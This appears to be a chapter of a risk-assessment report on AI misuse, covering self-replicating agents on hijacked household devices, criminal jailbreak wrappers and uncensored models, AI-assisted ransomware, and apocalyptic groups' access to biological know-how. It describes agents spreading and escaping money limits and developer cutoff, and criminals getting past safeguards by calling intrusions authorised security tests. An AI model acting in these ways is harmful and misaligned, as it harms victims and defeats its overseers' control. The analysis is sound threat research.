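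An agent may not need a data centre either. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe experiments at Anthropic with cheap hardware like that in TV boxes and smart ovens. Fifteen TV boxes costing about $55 each could together run a small model, though slowly. In a simulated network of eight machines, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could complete single steps but not combine them, and Zhou and Freeman expect smaller models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

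Gregory Kurtzer, who runs a software company, objected that the researchers had launched the agents, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). This is a good reason to doubt that an agent would spread unprompted or get through real defences. It matters less for people who set agents loose, because they would launch the agents and tell them to spread, and many household devices have poor security.

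Whether such an agent lasted would depend on how quickly people removed it. Suppose that each copy makes b new copies a day and that defenders remove a fraction m of all copies each day. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is roughly

N₀ × e^((b − m)t)

The population grows if b is larger than m and dies out if b is smaller. Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days with nobody removing any, b would be about 0.23, and one copy would become a million in 60 days if there were enough vulnerable devices. To shrink the population, defenders would have to find and clean each device within about 4.3 days on average. A company with a security team might manage that, but the owner of a cheap TV box may never notice the infection.

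Outside a test, no one has shown an agent that keeps replicating without help while acquiring resources and avoiding detection. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews Pan's and Black's studies and finds that they point in opposite directions. Neither study shows such an agent. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) likewise treats break-ins and break-outs as having already happened, and full escape as hypothetical but perhaps near.

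### What still stops them

The table shows how the usual ways of stopping an agent depend on where its model runs.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model on rented servers | Open-weight model on hijacked devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer can cut it off | Yes | No | No |
| It stops when the money runs out | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hosting company can switch it off | Yes | Yes, one host at a time | No |
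| Stopping its owner stops the agent | Usually | Only if the owner still controls it | No |

Developers can cut off only the agents they recognise. Rathbun's operator made the agent harder to recognise just by changing models, and an agent that uses an open-weight model, perhaps an uncensored one, can run without a developer's services. The most dependable limit at present is running out of money, which stops an agent even if nobody notices a problem. But an agent that can break into computers escapes this limit, because it can run on them for free.

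Courts can act only against the people behind an agent. Smith accuses iLands of ignoring CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email, which requires senders to let people opt out. An identifiable company with money to lose has reason to worry about that accusation, and iLands did add an unsubscribe link. Rathbun's operator, however, is still anonymous. Even if a court found the owner of a self-copying agent and ordered them to shut it down, they might be unable to.

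An agent that survived could become more capable over time. Automaton's design already includes switching to better models. If a developer published the weights of a more capable model years later, an agent that was only a nuisance in 2026 could switch to it and become dangerous while still pursuing its original goal.

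## Criminal groups

Criminals use AI constantly but almost never build it. They rent, steal or download legitimate companies' models, so the danger they pose depends heavily on what those companies release and how well they secure the models they keep private. Most criminals want money, and a catastrophe would hurt their profits, so they have good reason not to seek one. They have much less reason to avoid a small risk of causing one.

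### The market for "unrestricted" models

The trade in AI for crime began to grow quickly in 2023 with a chatbot named WormGPT. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes advertisements on Hack Forums that promoted WormGPT as an uncensored alternative to legitimate models for all kinds of illegal work. WormGPT's creator closed it in August 2023 after heavy attention from police and the press, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026).

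Later tools reused the WormGPT name, but Rapid7, a security company, finds that they share no code with the original. Many are "wrappers", which pass the customer's questions to a commercial model along with hidden instructions meant to get past its safeguards. One, posted on a criminal forum in February 2025, ran on xAI's Grok, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. SOCRadar, another security company, bought access to a WormGPT in 2026. It received access through the messaging service Telegram within an hour, and its testers found the tool "mediocre at best".

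Some sellers claim to offer more than a wrapper around a mainstream model. Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month, supposedly runs an uncensored model on its own computers. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho, concludes that it almost certainly relies on mainstream models such as Google's. At the end of 2025 they knew of no real homegrown model running on criminals' own machines. They think relying on mainstream models makes economic sense, because tricking a model that cost billions of dollars to develop is much cheaper than building a worse one. In 2026, ReliaQuest described the same preference, along with a trade in discounted AI accounts, tricks for getting past safeguards, and lists of uncensored models.

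A criminal who depends on a company's model can lose access to it at any time. Several malicious programs use a commercial model to write part of their code after they infect a computer, and they stop working properly once the company cancels the account. Academics at New York University built a prototype of ransomware (a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that avoids this problem by downloading a whole model to each infected machine. The download is 11 gigabytes, which a victim's security staff would probably notice. Researchers who found the prototype in August 2025 initially mistook it for real ransomware.

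### Where the uncensored models come from

Criminals can also use an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody else has removed. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how people make and use such models. Testing all 700,000 language models on Hugging Face was impractical, because just installing them one after another, at ten minutes each, would have taken 13 years.

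The researchers instead mapped how 17,104 models and their training data were derived from one another, and labelled 1,218 models that they knew to be uncensored. A program then classified the rest, assuming that a model is probably uncensored if it has an uncensored parent or toxic training data. It identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested 84 of these, picked at random, and all were uncensored, which suggests an error rate below about 4%.

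Very few of the makers had trained a whole model. Of the 562 models whose descriptions specified the method, 523 were made by adjusting a small part of an existing model, 27 by retraining all of an existing model's parameters, and 12 by what their makers described as training. Even the original WormGPT was advertised as using GPT-J-6B, a small model that anyone could download.

The total is weak evidence about crime, because Lin and colleagues also counted models that had never learned to refuse anything, such as Mistral's basic 7-billion-parameter model, which had 19 million downloads. They found 52 websites that ran uncensored models, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Only 32 of the 16,106 listings they collected from three criminal forums concerned these models. Twenty of those advertised services, and most of the others taught readers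 to build their own. The researchers searched for the names of known models and left out private groups, so they probably missed a good deal. They also did the search before open-weight models became good at hacking.

### What investigators have caught

In May 2026 Google described criminals who had found a flaw in a popular administration tool, unknown to the tool's developer, and planned to use it against many organisations at once. The flaw let an attacker who had a valid password skip the second login step. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) expresses high confidence that a model, probably not Google's own, helped to find and exploit the flaw. The criminals' code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google alerted the developer and may have prevented the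 attack.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several operators the company suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Others gained access to an airline's records on tens of millions of passengers. Those who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. They wanted a ransom, but the same access would be useful to someone who wanted to damage the electricity grid.

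These criminals used Anthropic's ordinary models. The company found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, perhaps because the safeguards worked or because it missed some cases.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk based on the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. About two-thirds of the users had a model help write malicious software, but only 6.5% used one to move from computer to computer inside a victim's network. Users' technical skill poorly predicted the rest of the score, which fits the view that AI is making skill less important.

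The rise from 33% to 56% may exaggerate the change. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to it. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, including those of government-backed hackers as well as criminals. The score measures how worrying a case looks, so it can be high even if the attack would have failed.

Anthropic and Google mostly see what they catch on their own services, so their reports overstate how much criminals depend on commercial models. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own servers does not appear in a developer's records. Evidence from the criminals' own computers avoids this problem. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes files that the security company Sophos recovered from the gang behind Aur0ra ransomware. The gang gave agents stolen logins and let them search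 for passwords and move through victims' networks. It used models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot, and got past their safeguards by calling the break-ins authorised security tests. People still handled the initial break-in and the release of the ransomware.

The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a similar arrangement among partners of two other gangs, INC and The Gentlemen. Their AI agents carried out the intrusions, but a person approved every step. Investigators estimate that they targeted 62 organisations. In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described another attack, carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent running in a loop.

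The most recent cases suggest that people are doing less of the work in cyberattacks. One profit-seeking attacker used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. In June, Rapid7 thought that criminals were not adopting fully autonomous hacking as expected. By November, Google announced in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". But Google was promoting its own security products, and people still made the most important decisions in the ransomware cases. That may soon change, because waiting for a person's approval slows an attack.

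### Whether profit restrains them

Criminals are arguably less worrying because, to profit, they need living victims and money that still has value. A gang that frightens governments badly enough will have intelligence agencies after it as well as the police. Publicity alone led WormGPT's creator to abandon the project.

Two attacks on essential services in May 2021 test this argument. The ransomware gang DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. DarkSide quickly said that it wanted to make money, not to cause problems for society, and promised to vet its partners' targets. It closed within days, after losing control of its servers. Another gang, Conti, crippled Ireland's health service. Conti provided the key to unlock the computers for free but still demanded money not to publish patients' data, and the hospitals took months to recover.

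The restraint did not last. The FBI linked many of the people behind a later gang, ALPHV, to DarkSide. After the FBI disrupted ALPHV in December 2023, the gang told its partners that they could attack hospitals and nuclear power plants. It kept its ban on targets in Russia and neighbouring countries, presumably because the police there could reach its members. Two months later one of its partners attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. ALPHV kept the $22 million ransom and shut down, and the partner complained publicly of being cheated out of its share. In 2024 another gang attacked a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital later confirmed that the delay in testing had contributed to a patient's death.

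Criminals therefore seem to respond more to the threat of arrest than to the harm they cause, and a gang already being hunted may decide it has little left to lose. Still, these attacks were far from catastrophic, and even ALPHV's members had a reason to avoid catastrophe, since they could not have spent the money if society had collapsed.

Self-spreading programs are a harder test of criminals' care, because they can do far more damage than their makers intended. The best-known examples came from governments. WannaCry, which the United States and Britain blame on North Korea, infected more than 200,000 computers in 2017 and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence aimed at Ukraine the same year, caused roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide. Conficker, which spread to millions of computers from 2008, was probably the work of ordinary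 criminals. They made little use of it, perhaps because so many investigators were watching, but it kept infecting machines for years.

The WannaCry worm earned only about $140,000 in ransoms, or 70 cents per computer. Worms have been a poor way to make money, which helps to explain why ransomware gangs usually break into one network at a time. An AI agent that spread like a worm could make more money if it could identify the victims worth robbing and negotiate with each of them. It could also run on the hijacked computers for free. A gang would then have a financial reason to release such an agent, even though it might not be able to stop it.

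The profit motive also does little to stop criminals from taking small risks of catastrophe. Suppose an attack would earn a gang $10 million, and its members value their own lives and future income at $1 billion. They lose on average only if the chance of a catastrophe is above 1%. At one in 10,000, their expected loss is $100,000, so they go ahead. A hundred such attacks a year, if their risks were independent, would together carry about a 1% chance of catastrophe. Like a startup that cannot pay for the damage it might cause, the gang would bear only a tiny share of the losses.

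Some criminals might profit from threatening a catastrophe. A gang could demand money from a government in return for not releasing a virus, and it would need to have the virus to make the threat credible. Even if the gang never intended to release the virus, it might do so by accident. The best reason to think this unlikely is that a gang that made such a threat would be pursued harder than any ransomware gang has been.

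Most gangs are malicious towards their victims but at worst reckless about catastrophe.

### What criminals could pass on

Criminals may be more dangerous as suppliers than as attackers. The operator in the INC case also provided servers and tools to several ransomware partners. Someone who sells to anyone with money doesn't need to know what the buyer wants, and a buyer with much worse aims can easily pose as another fraudster. Some people who only want money will even seek out a customer who wants mass murder. In 2015 the Associated Press reported that smugglers in Moldova had offered radioactive caesium for sale and wanted a buyer from Islamic State. The deal was a police trap, and the sample was less radioactive than the smugglers had promised.

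What a criminal sells determines how dangerous the sale is and whether anyone can undo it.

| What the criminal sells | What the buyer gets | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen AI account | A closed model with its safeguards | Yes, once somebody notices |
| A wrapper around a closed model | The same, with tricks for avoiding refusals | Yes, though the seller can open new accounts |
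| A service running an uncensored open-weight model | A model that refuses little or nothing | No |
| The stolen weights of a closed model | Everything the model can do, possibly before its release | No |

Stolen accounts are already common. Software connects to a paid model with an API key, which works like a password, and careless programmers often leave keys where anyone can find them. Anthropic explains that a thief can sell a key, run attacks at the owner's expense, and make the attacks look like the owner's activity. One suspected ShinyHunters operator used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but gave customers a different model and stole their Claude logins to sell to other resellers.

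A Russian-speaking thief who had previously robbed hotel booking and financial companies stole keys from a company that works with AI developers, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The thief's stated aim was to get access to an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen attempts failed, and Anthropic's own systems were not breached. If an attempt had succeeded, the thief would probably have gained only access, which Anthropic could have cut off, and not the weights. But *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that attackers are also targeting companies' proprietary AI assets. Selling the weights of a dangerous model once could make far more harm possible than years of ransomware.

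### What would make them more dangerous

Criminals' dependence on commercial models protects everyone else a little, because a company that detects them can ban them and warn their victims. But this protection is weakening. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no uncensored model a criminal could run privately was as powerful as the commercial model behind Xanthorox. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has since changed that, at least for hacking. Criminals may still prefer commercial models because stolen access is free and calling an attack a security test often works. Better safeguards would stop some criminals but push others towards models they can run privately.

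More money would not necessarily lead criminals to train their own models. US prosecutors allege that the leader of the ransomware gang LockBit personally received at least $100 million. If training costs fall by two-thirds each year, then in about a year and a half that sum would be enough to train a model as capable as one that costs $500 million today. But by then somebody would probably have published an equally capable model, which the gang could download for free.

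Rich gangs are more likely to spend money on running models. At the price British government testers paid for GLM-5.2, $1 million would cover more than 21,000 long attempts to break into a simulated company network. Real networks have defenders, and many attempts would fail. But a gang with that much computing power could attack thousands of organisations at once without recruiting thousands of skilled hackers.

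## Apocalyptic and omnicidal movements

Criminals need a society in which to spend their money, but a few people want society to end. An omnicidal person wants to kill everyone, or is willing to do so to achieve some other aim. Torres argues that anyone who would deliberately press a button that caused human extinction would have to want everyone else dead and place no value on their own survival. That excludes nearly all governments and political terrorists. Al-Qaeda, for example, killed thousands of people to change how the rest lived.

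Many people who hope for a catastrophe would be satisfied with less than extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) lists four possible aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. A plague that killed nine in ten people would achieve the first aim and probably the second, but not the last.

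### Why anyone would want it

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) identifies three sets of beliefs that could lead a group to try to destroy humanity. The most familiar is that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one. It appears in extreme versions of most major religions, in new religious movements, and in groups that expect salvation from aliens. Believers are dangerous only if they think they must destroy the world themselves rather than wait for it to end. Heaven's Gate, an American group that hoped to leave Earth on a spacecraft, ended in 1997 when 39 members killed themselves without attacking anyone else.

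Some extreme environmentalists think humanity, or at least civilisation, must end so that the rest of nature can flourish. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto calls humankind an "alien species" and a "virus". RISE, a radical American group, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if he could kill millions by pressing a button, but he spent his life fishing and writing.

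The third set of beliefs, negative utilitarianism, comes from moral philosophy. It holds that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and its strongest version holds that only reducing suffering matters. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler who accepted the strongest version, and had a weapon that could kill everyone painlessly, would have a duty to use it. Smart intended this "benevolent world-exploder" as an objection to the theory. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted negative utilitarianism as its platform. A negative utilitarian also has a strong reason not to try to kill everyone, because an attempt that failed or only partly succeeded would cause enormous suffering.

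Individuals may not need an ideology to want to destroy the world. Torres thinks the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button if they had had one. Torres also thinks people with private grievances are probably the largest group of potential world-destroyers. But most grievances have a target. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) classifies seven incidents, 9% of the year's total, as driven by grievance, and in those the attackers wanted to hurt particular people or groups. Somebody who hates their classmates may not hate strangers on another continent, so Torres's guess about the button is hard to test.

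Almost everyone who holds related beliefs is peaceful. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a US survey of 1,409 people in which nearly a third said the world would end within their lifetime. That would be tens of millions of Americans. If even one in a million of them had tried to hasten the end, the police would have dozens of such cases. Most environmentalists and negative utilitarians want less suffering and would be horrified by mass murder.

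### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other known group to combining an apocalyptic aim with the resources to pursue it. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The Spokesman-Review reported that US Senate investigators believed the sect had $1 billion in available cash. It recruited scientists and doctors and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons.

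In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable but that they alone would survive, and finally that they should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been the parliamentary election of February 1990, in which the sect spent heavily and its candidates lost badly. That April, Asahara declared that mass destruction was necessary to purify the world, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

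The sect had already killed people by then. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave, members murdered him. Later in 1989 they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for those involved to leave.

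Aum tried biological weapons first and failed in ten attempts, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which Danzig, Sageman and Leighton interviewed members in prison, some of them on death row. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

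The sect had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 660. The target was a dormitory where three judges hearing a lawsuit against the sect were living (Olson 1999, *Aum Shinrikyo*). On March 20, 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. The police counted 13 dead, and 6,226 people reported injuries (*The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*). Some later counts put the deaths at 14.

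Kallenborn and Ackerman describe Aum's subway attack as an attempt to start an apocalyptic war, but the sect's leaders also expected the police to arrest them soon and hoped to disrupt the investigation. Both of the sect's deadliest attacks served an ordinary criminal purpose as well as a religious one, so even a group that wants the world to end may kill mostly to protect itself.

### Why 13 people died and not thousands

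Aum's biological weapons did not work, but its sarin did. Sarin is not contagious, and the members released it crudely. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* suggests that the sect could have killed hundreds and perhaps thousands if it had carried out its original plan.

One reading is that mass killing is very hard, as Peter Bergen, a journalist and historian of terrorism, argues in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed more people than live in New York City, yet its chemical weapons were crude. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, one of America's leading biological weapons researchers, was behind the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. By comparison, a man with no terrorist training killed 49 people with semi-automatic weapons in a nightclub in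 Orlando, Florida, in 2016.

After the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, several American politicians and scholars expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). About three decades later, this has not happened.

The other reading is that Aum had nearly everything except competence. It had money, premises, obedient members and a leader who kept trying after repeated failures. The head of its biological programme had trained in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria, which the sect was working with. Bleek attributes the failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept. Modern AI models provide roughly the help Aum lacked, which is patient advice based on broad scientific knowledge.

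Bleek also thinks that if Aum had overcome the first obstacle, several others would probably have stopped it. In an invented example, a group with a 30% chance of passing each of a project's five stages has a 0.24% chance of completing all five. An expert who raises the chance at one stage to 90% triples the overall chance to 0.73%. An adviser who raises it to only 60% at every stage increases the overall chance to 7.8%, about 32 times the original. Having many obstacles therefore protects well against a group with a specialist's help, but less well against one with a model that helps a little at every stage.

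Aum might have ignored an AI model's advice, though, as it ignored its own evidence. The sect carried out attacks after its own tests had shown no effect, and it moved from one fantastic idea to another, including a machine for making earthquakes.

### The argument from large numbers

Even if almost nobody wants to end the world, there are 8 billion people. Kallenborn and Ackerman are nearly sure that a few of them will come to see killing everyone as the solution to their troubles. Let N be the world's population, w the share of people with such a wish, and a the share of those people who are able to carry it out. The expected number of people who are both willing and able is

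N × w × a

The following figures are invented. If one person in 100 million wants to kill everyone, there are 80 such people worldwide. If one in 1,000 of them is able to, the expected number of people with both the desire and the ability is 0.08, which means there is roughly an 8% chance that at least one exists. If AI makes one in ten of them able to, the expected number is 8 and there is almost certainly at least one, even though the number of people who want to kill everyone hasn't changed.

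No survey seems to have measured w, the share of people who want to kill everyone, and an ordinary survey could not. UBC's survey covered when people thought the world would end and whether they would fear or welcome it, but welcoming the end is very different from wanting to cause it. If the true rate were one in 100 million, a sample of 1,409 people would almost certainly include nobody who wanted to kill everyone. If one respondent in 1,000 jokingly claimed to want this, the survey would overstate the rate 100,000-fold.

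Transformer offers some indirect evidence. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and related sciences, and biological attacks are still extremely rare. This is reassuring about biologists in general but is weak evidence for or against the figure of one in 100 million. That rate predicts only 0.0025 people who want to kill everyone among the 250,000 who would have earned such doctorates over 25 years. The absence of omnicidal attacks by biologists is much better evidence against a rate of one in 10,000, which would predict 25.

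The share who are able is just as uncertain, and omnicidal people may be much less capable than average. Becoming a skilled biologist takes years of steady work with other people, which somebody in deep despair or with severe delusions may find impossible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will remove this protection by giving malicious but otherwise average people access to the intelligence they lack. If so, AI would most help the people whose lack of skill now prevents the most harm.

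The difficulty of recruiting a group is another protection. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that a small group is much better placed than an individual to cause a global catastrophe, but that its members usually all need to share the aim. Few ideologies can persuade several competent people to help kill everyone they know, and each new recruit might go to the police.

Aum shows that a leader doesn't need thousands of people who want the world to end. About a dozen members of its inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary members worked in the weapons facilities, often without knowing what they were for. An AI model might reduce the number further by doing work that once required a recruit, who might have gone to the police. The model's developer could report the group, but only if it was monitoring how the model was used.

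The wish to end the world also has to last as long as the project does. Many people have moments of rage or despair in which they might do it if it were instant, but few would still want to after years of failed experiments. If half of those who start give up each year, about 3% are left after five years. Shortening the project to one year would leave 50%, or 16 times as many, without making anyone more hostile. *The desire to end the world*, an online discussion, makes the related point that people with a sustained desire would act long before the technology became easy enough for a flash of anger to matter. The first attempts would therefore probably come from a small group of unusually determined people, which is some comfort, although Aum kept going for five years.

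Most of the increase from 0.08 to 8 therefore depends on the assumption that AI can make such people a hundred times as likely to be able to carry out their aims. Researchers have begun to test a small part of that assumption.

### How much AI helps with biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. The volunteers worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

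Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to draw any conclusion from. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a skilled person's hands teaches things that text does not.

But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with AI would finish and 12% of those without it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with AI got through, which suggests a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues combined the results statistically and estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks,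 with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4.

Applied to the invented figures above, an improvement of 1.3 times would raise the expected number of able people from 0.08 to about 0.1, and the top of the range would raise it to 0.19, both far below 8. The trial is only a rough guide. The volunteers were given a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But the volunteers also had no wish to do harm and could work on the tasks for only four hours a day, and the models are now more than a year old.

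AI helps people much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

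When Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on three kinds of computer-based biology work in *ABC-Bench*, every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In follow-up experiments, a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions that an OpenAI model had written. If robots can do more of the physical work, poor laboratory technique will be less of a barrier than it was in Hong and colleagues' trial.

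Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped, but they could check this for only one task, and nearly all their volunteers were beginners.

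### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Specialists who doubt that AI could help someone make a biological weapon often appeal to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study of Aum, thought this was why the sect had done better with chemistry than with biology. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel".

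Brent and McKelvey (2025), writing for the research organisation RAND, reject this reassurance in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that tacit knowledge consists of separate skills, most of which a model can explain in words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who killed 77 people in 2011. He had no scientific training, but he used material on the internet to learn how to make a bomb and solved unexpected problems as he went. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models could already guide a motivated user through difficult biological work.

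Breivik's bomb is a weak comparison if Danzig is right, because making it required chemistry, not work with living organisms. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an explainer on the RAND paper, reports that Brent and McKelvey consider Breivik's work more complex than handling animal viruses, but a more complex task doesn't necessarily require more practice. Accurate instructions from a model can also be insufficient, since almost none of Hong and colleagues' volunteers finished even with AI models to guide them.

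One result from the same trial supports Brent and McKelvey. Specialists had expected beginners to struggle with growing human cells because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of those with only the internet managed it. Experts may regard some skills as tacit only because they learned them in person. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, also outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problem-solving. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, suggests that people call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts, which a model can do without that experience.

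### How developers classify their models

Developers have become less confident that their models are safe in this respect. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the protections it reserves for models that might give substantial help with biological weapons, though it judged the next level of protection unnecessary. Later that year Meta rated two versions of Muse Spark "high risk".

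Because these ratings are precautions, a developer that cannot rule out a danger may apply safeguards to a model that poses none. Anthropic also admitted it was unsure how its test results related to the real world.

A newer trial shows how hard the question is to settle. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small experiment in which novices planned how to recreate a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, its new model, or Moonshot's Kimi K3. The novices did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. The comparison also measured only how much Beam would add to the help already available. If every developer used that standard, each new model could pass as long as it was only slightly more helpful than the last, even as the total amount of help kept growing.

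### Attacks in which AI has assisted

Violent people already use AI, but for aims far more limited than destroying humanity. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with a plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. They include terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence, but the organisation does not describe any of them as an attempt to destroy humanity. The average of just over two deaths per case is also consistent with conventional attacks.

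AI did not necessarily cause the deaths linked to it, since some attackers would have killed just as many people without a chatbot. But the count probably misses many cases. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that court cases reflect what people did months or years earlier and include only people who were charged. He is most concerned about people who radicalise themselves online, for whom a model's encouragement may matter as much as its information.

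Organised groups are also learning to use AI. Bergen describes a study in which Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and Islamic State members had come to train them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists tend to adopt cheap, reliable technology, so most will probably use AI to improve the methods they already have.

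### Whether they would want an uncontrolled AI

Someone who wants to end the world could also try to use an AI system itself as the weapon, by building one that nobody could control or by releasing one. In 2023, the creators of ChaosGPT gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity, apparently as a stunt. Torres notes that a programmer could deliberately make a superintelligent AI hostile to people. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that a terrorist could simply ignore safety standards.

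But an uncontrolled AI would be a poor tool for most of these ideologies. An AI that seized the planet's resources might leave nothing for believers who expect to inherit a purified Earth. Extreme environmentalists would risk the forests and animals they want to save. Negative utilitarians would have to worry that the AI might create new minds that suffer. Successionists, who would accept replacement by AI, mostly hope for worthy successors and don't want to kill anyone. An uncontrolled AI would best suit a person in despair who didn't care what came afterwards, but such a person is unlikely to have the computing power to build one.

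An apocalyptic group's chance of getting a dangerous AI depends on what it takes to build one. If it takes an enormous data centre, the main danger is an insider, such as a radicalised computer scientist who already has access. If an ordinary computer and a downloaded model are enough, far more people could try. Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe "existential spoilers", attacks that sabotage a protection against some other catastrophe. Removing the safeguards from a powerful AI that someone else had built would take much less skill than building one. The sabotage would lead to disaster only if the AI was already dangerous and nobody repaired the damage in time.

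Governments could make matters worse by overreacting. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a state that hurriedly removes the safeguards from a superintelligent AI to hunt down terrorists. Bergen cites the Iraq War as a real example. After the September 11 attacks, American leaders' fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped lead the country into the war, which killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians, far more people than any terrorist has killed with such a weapon.

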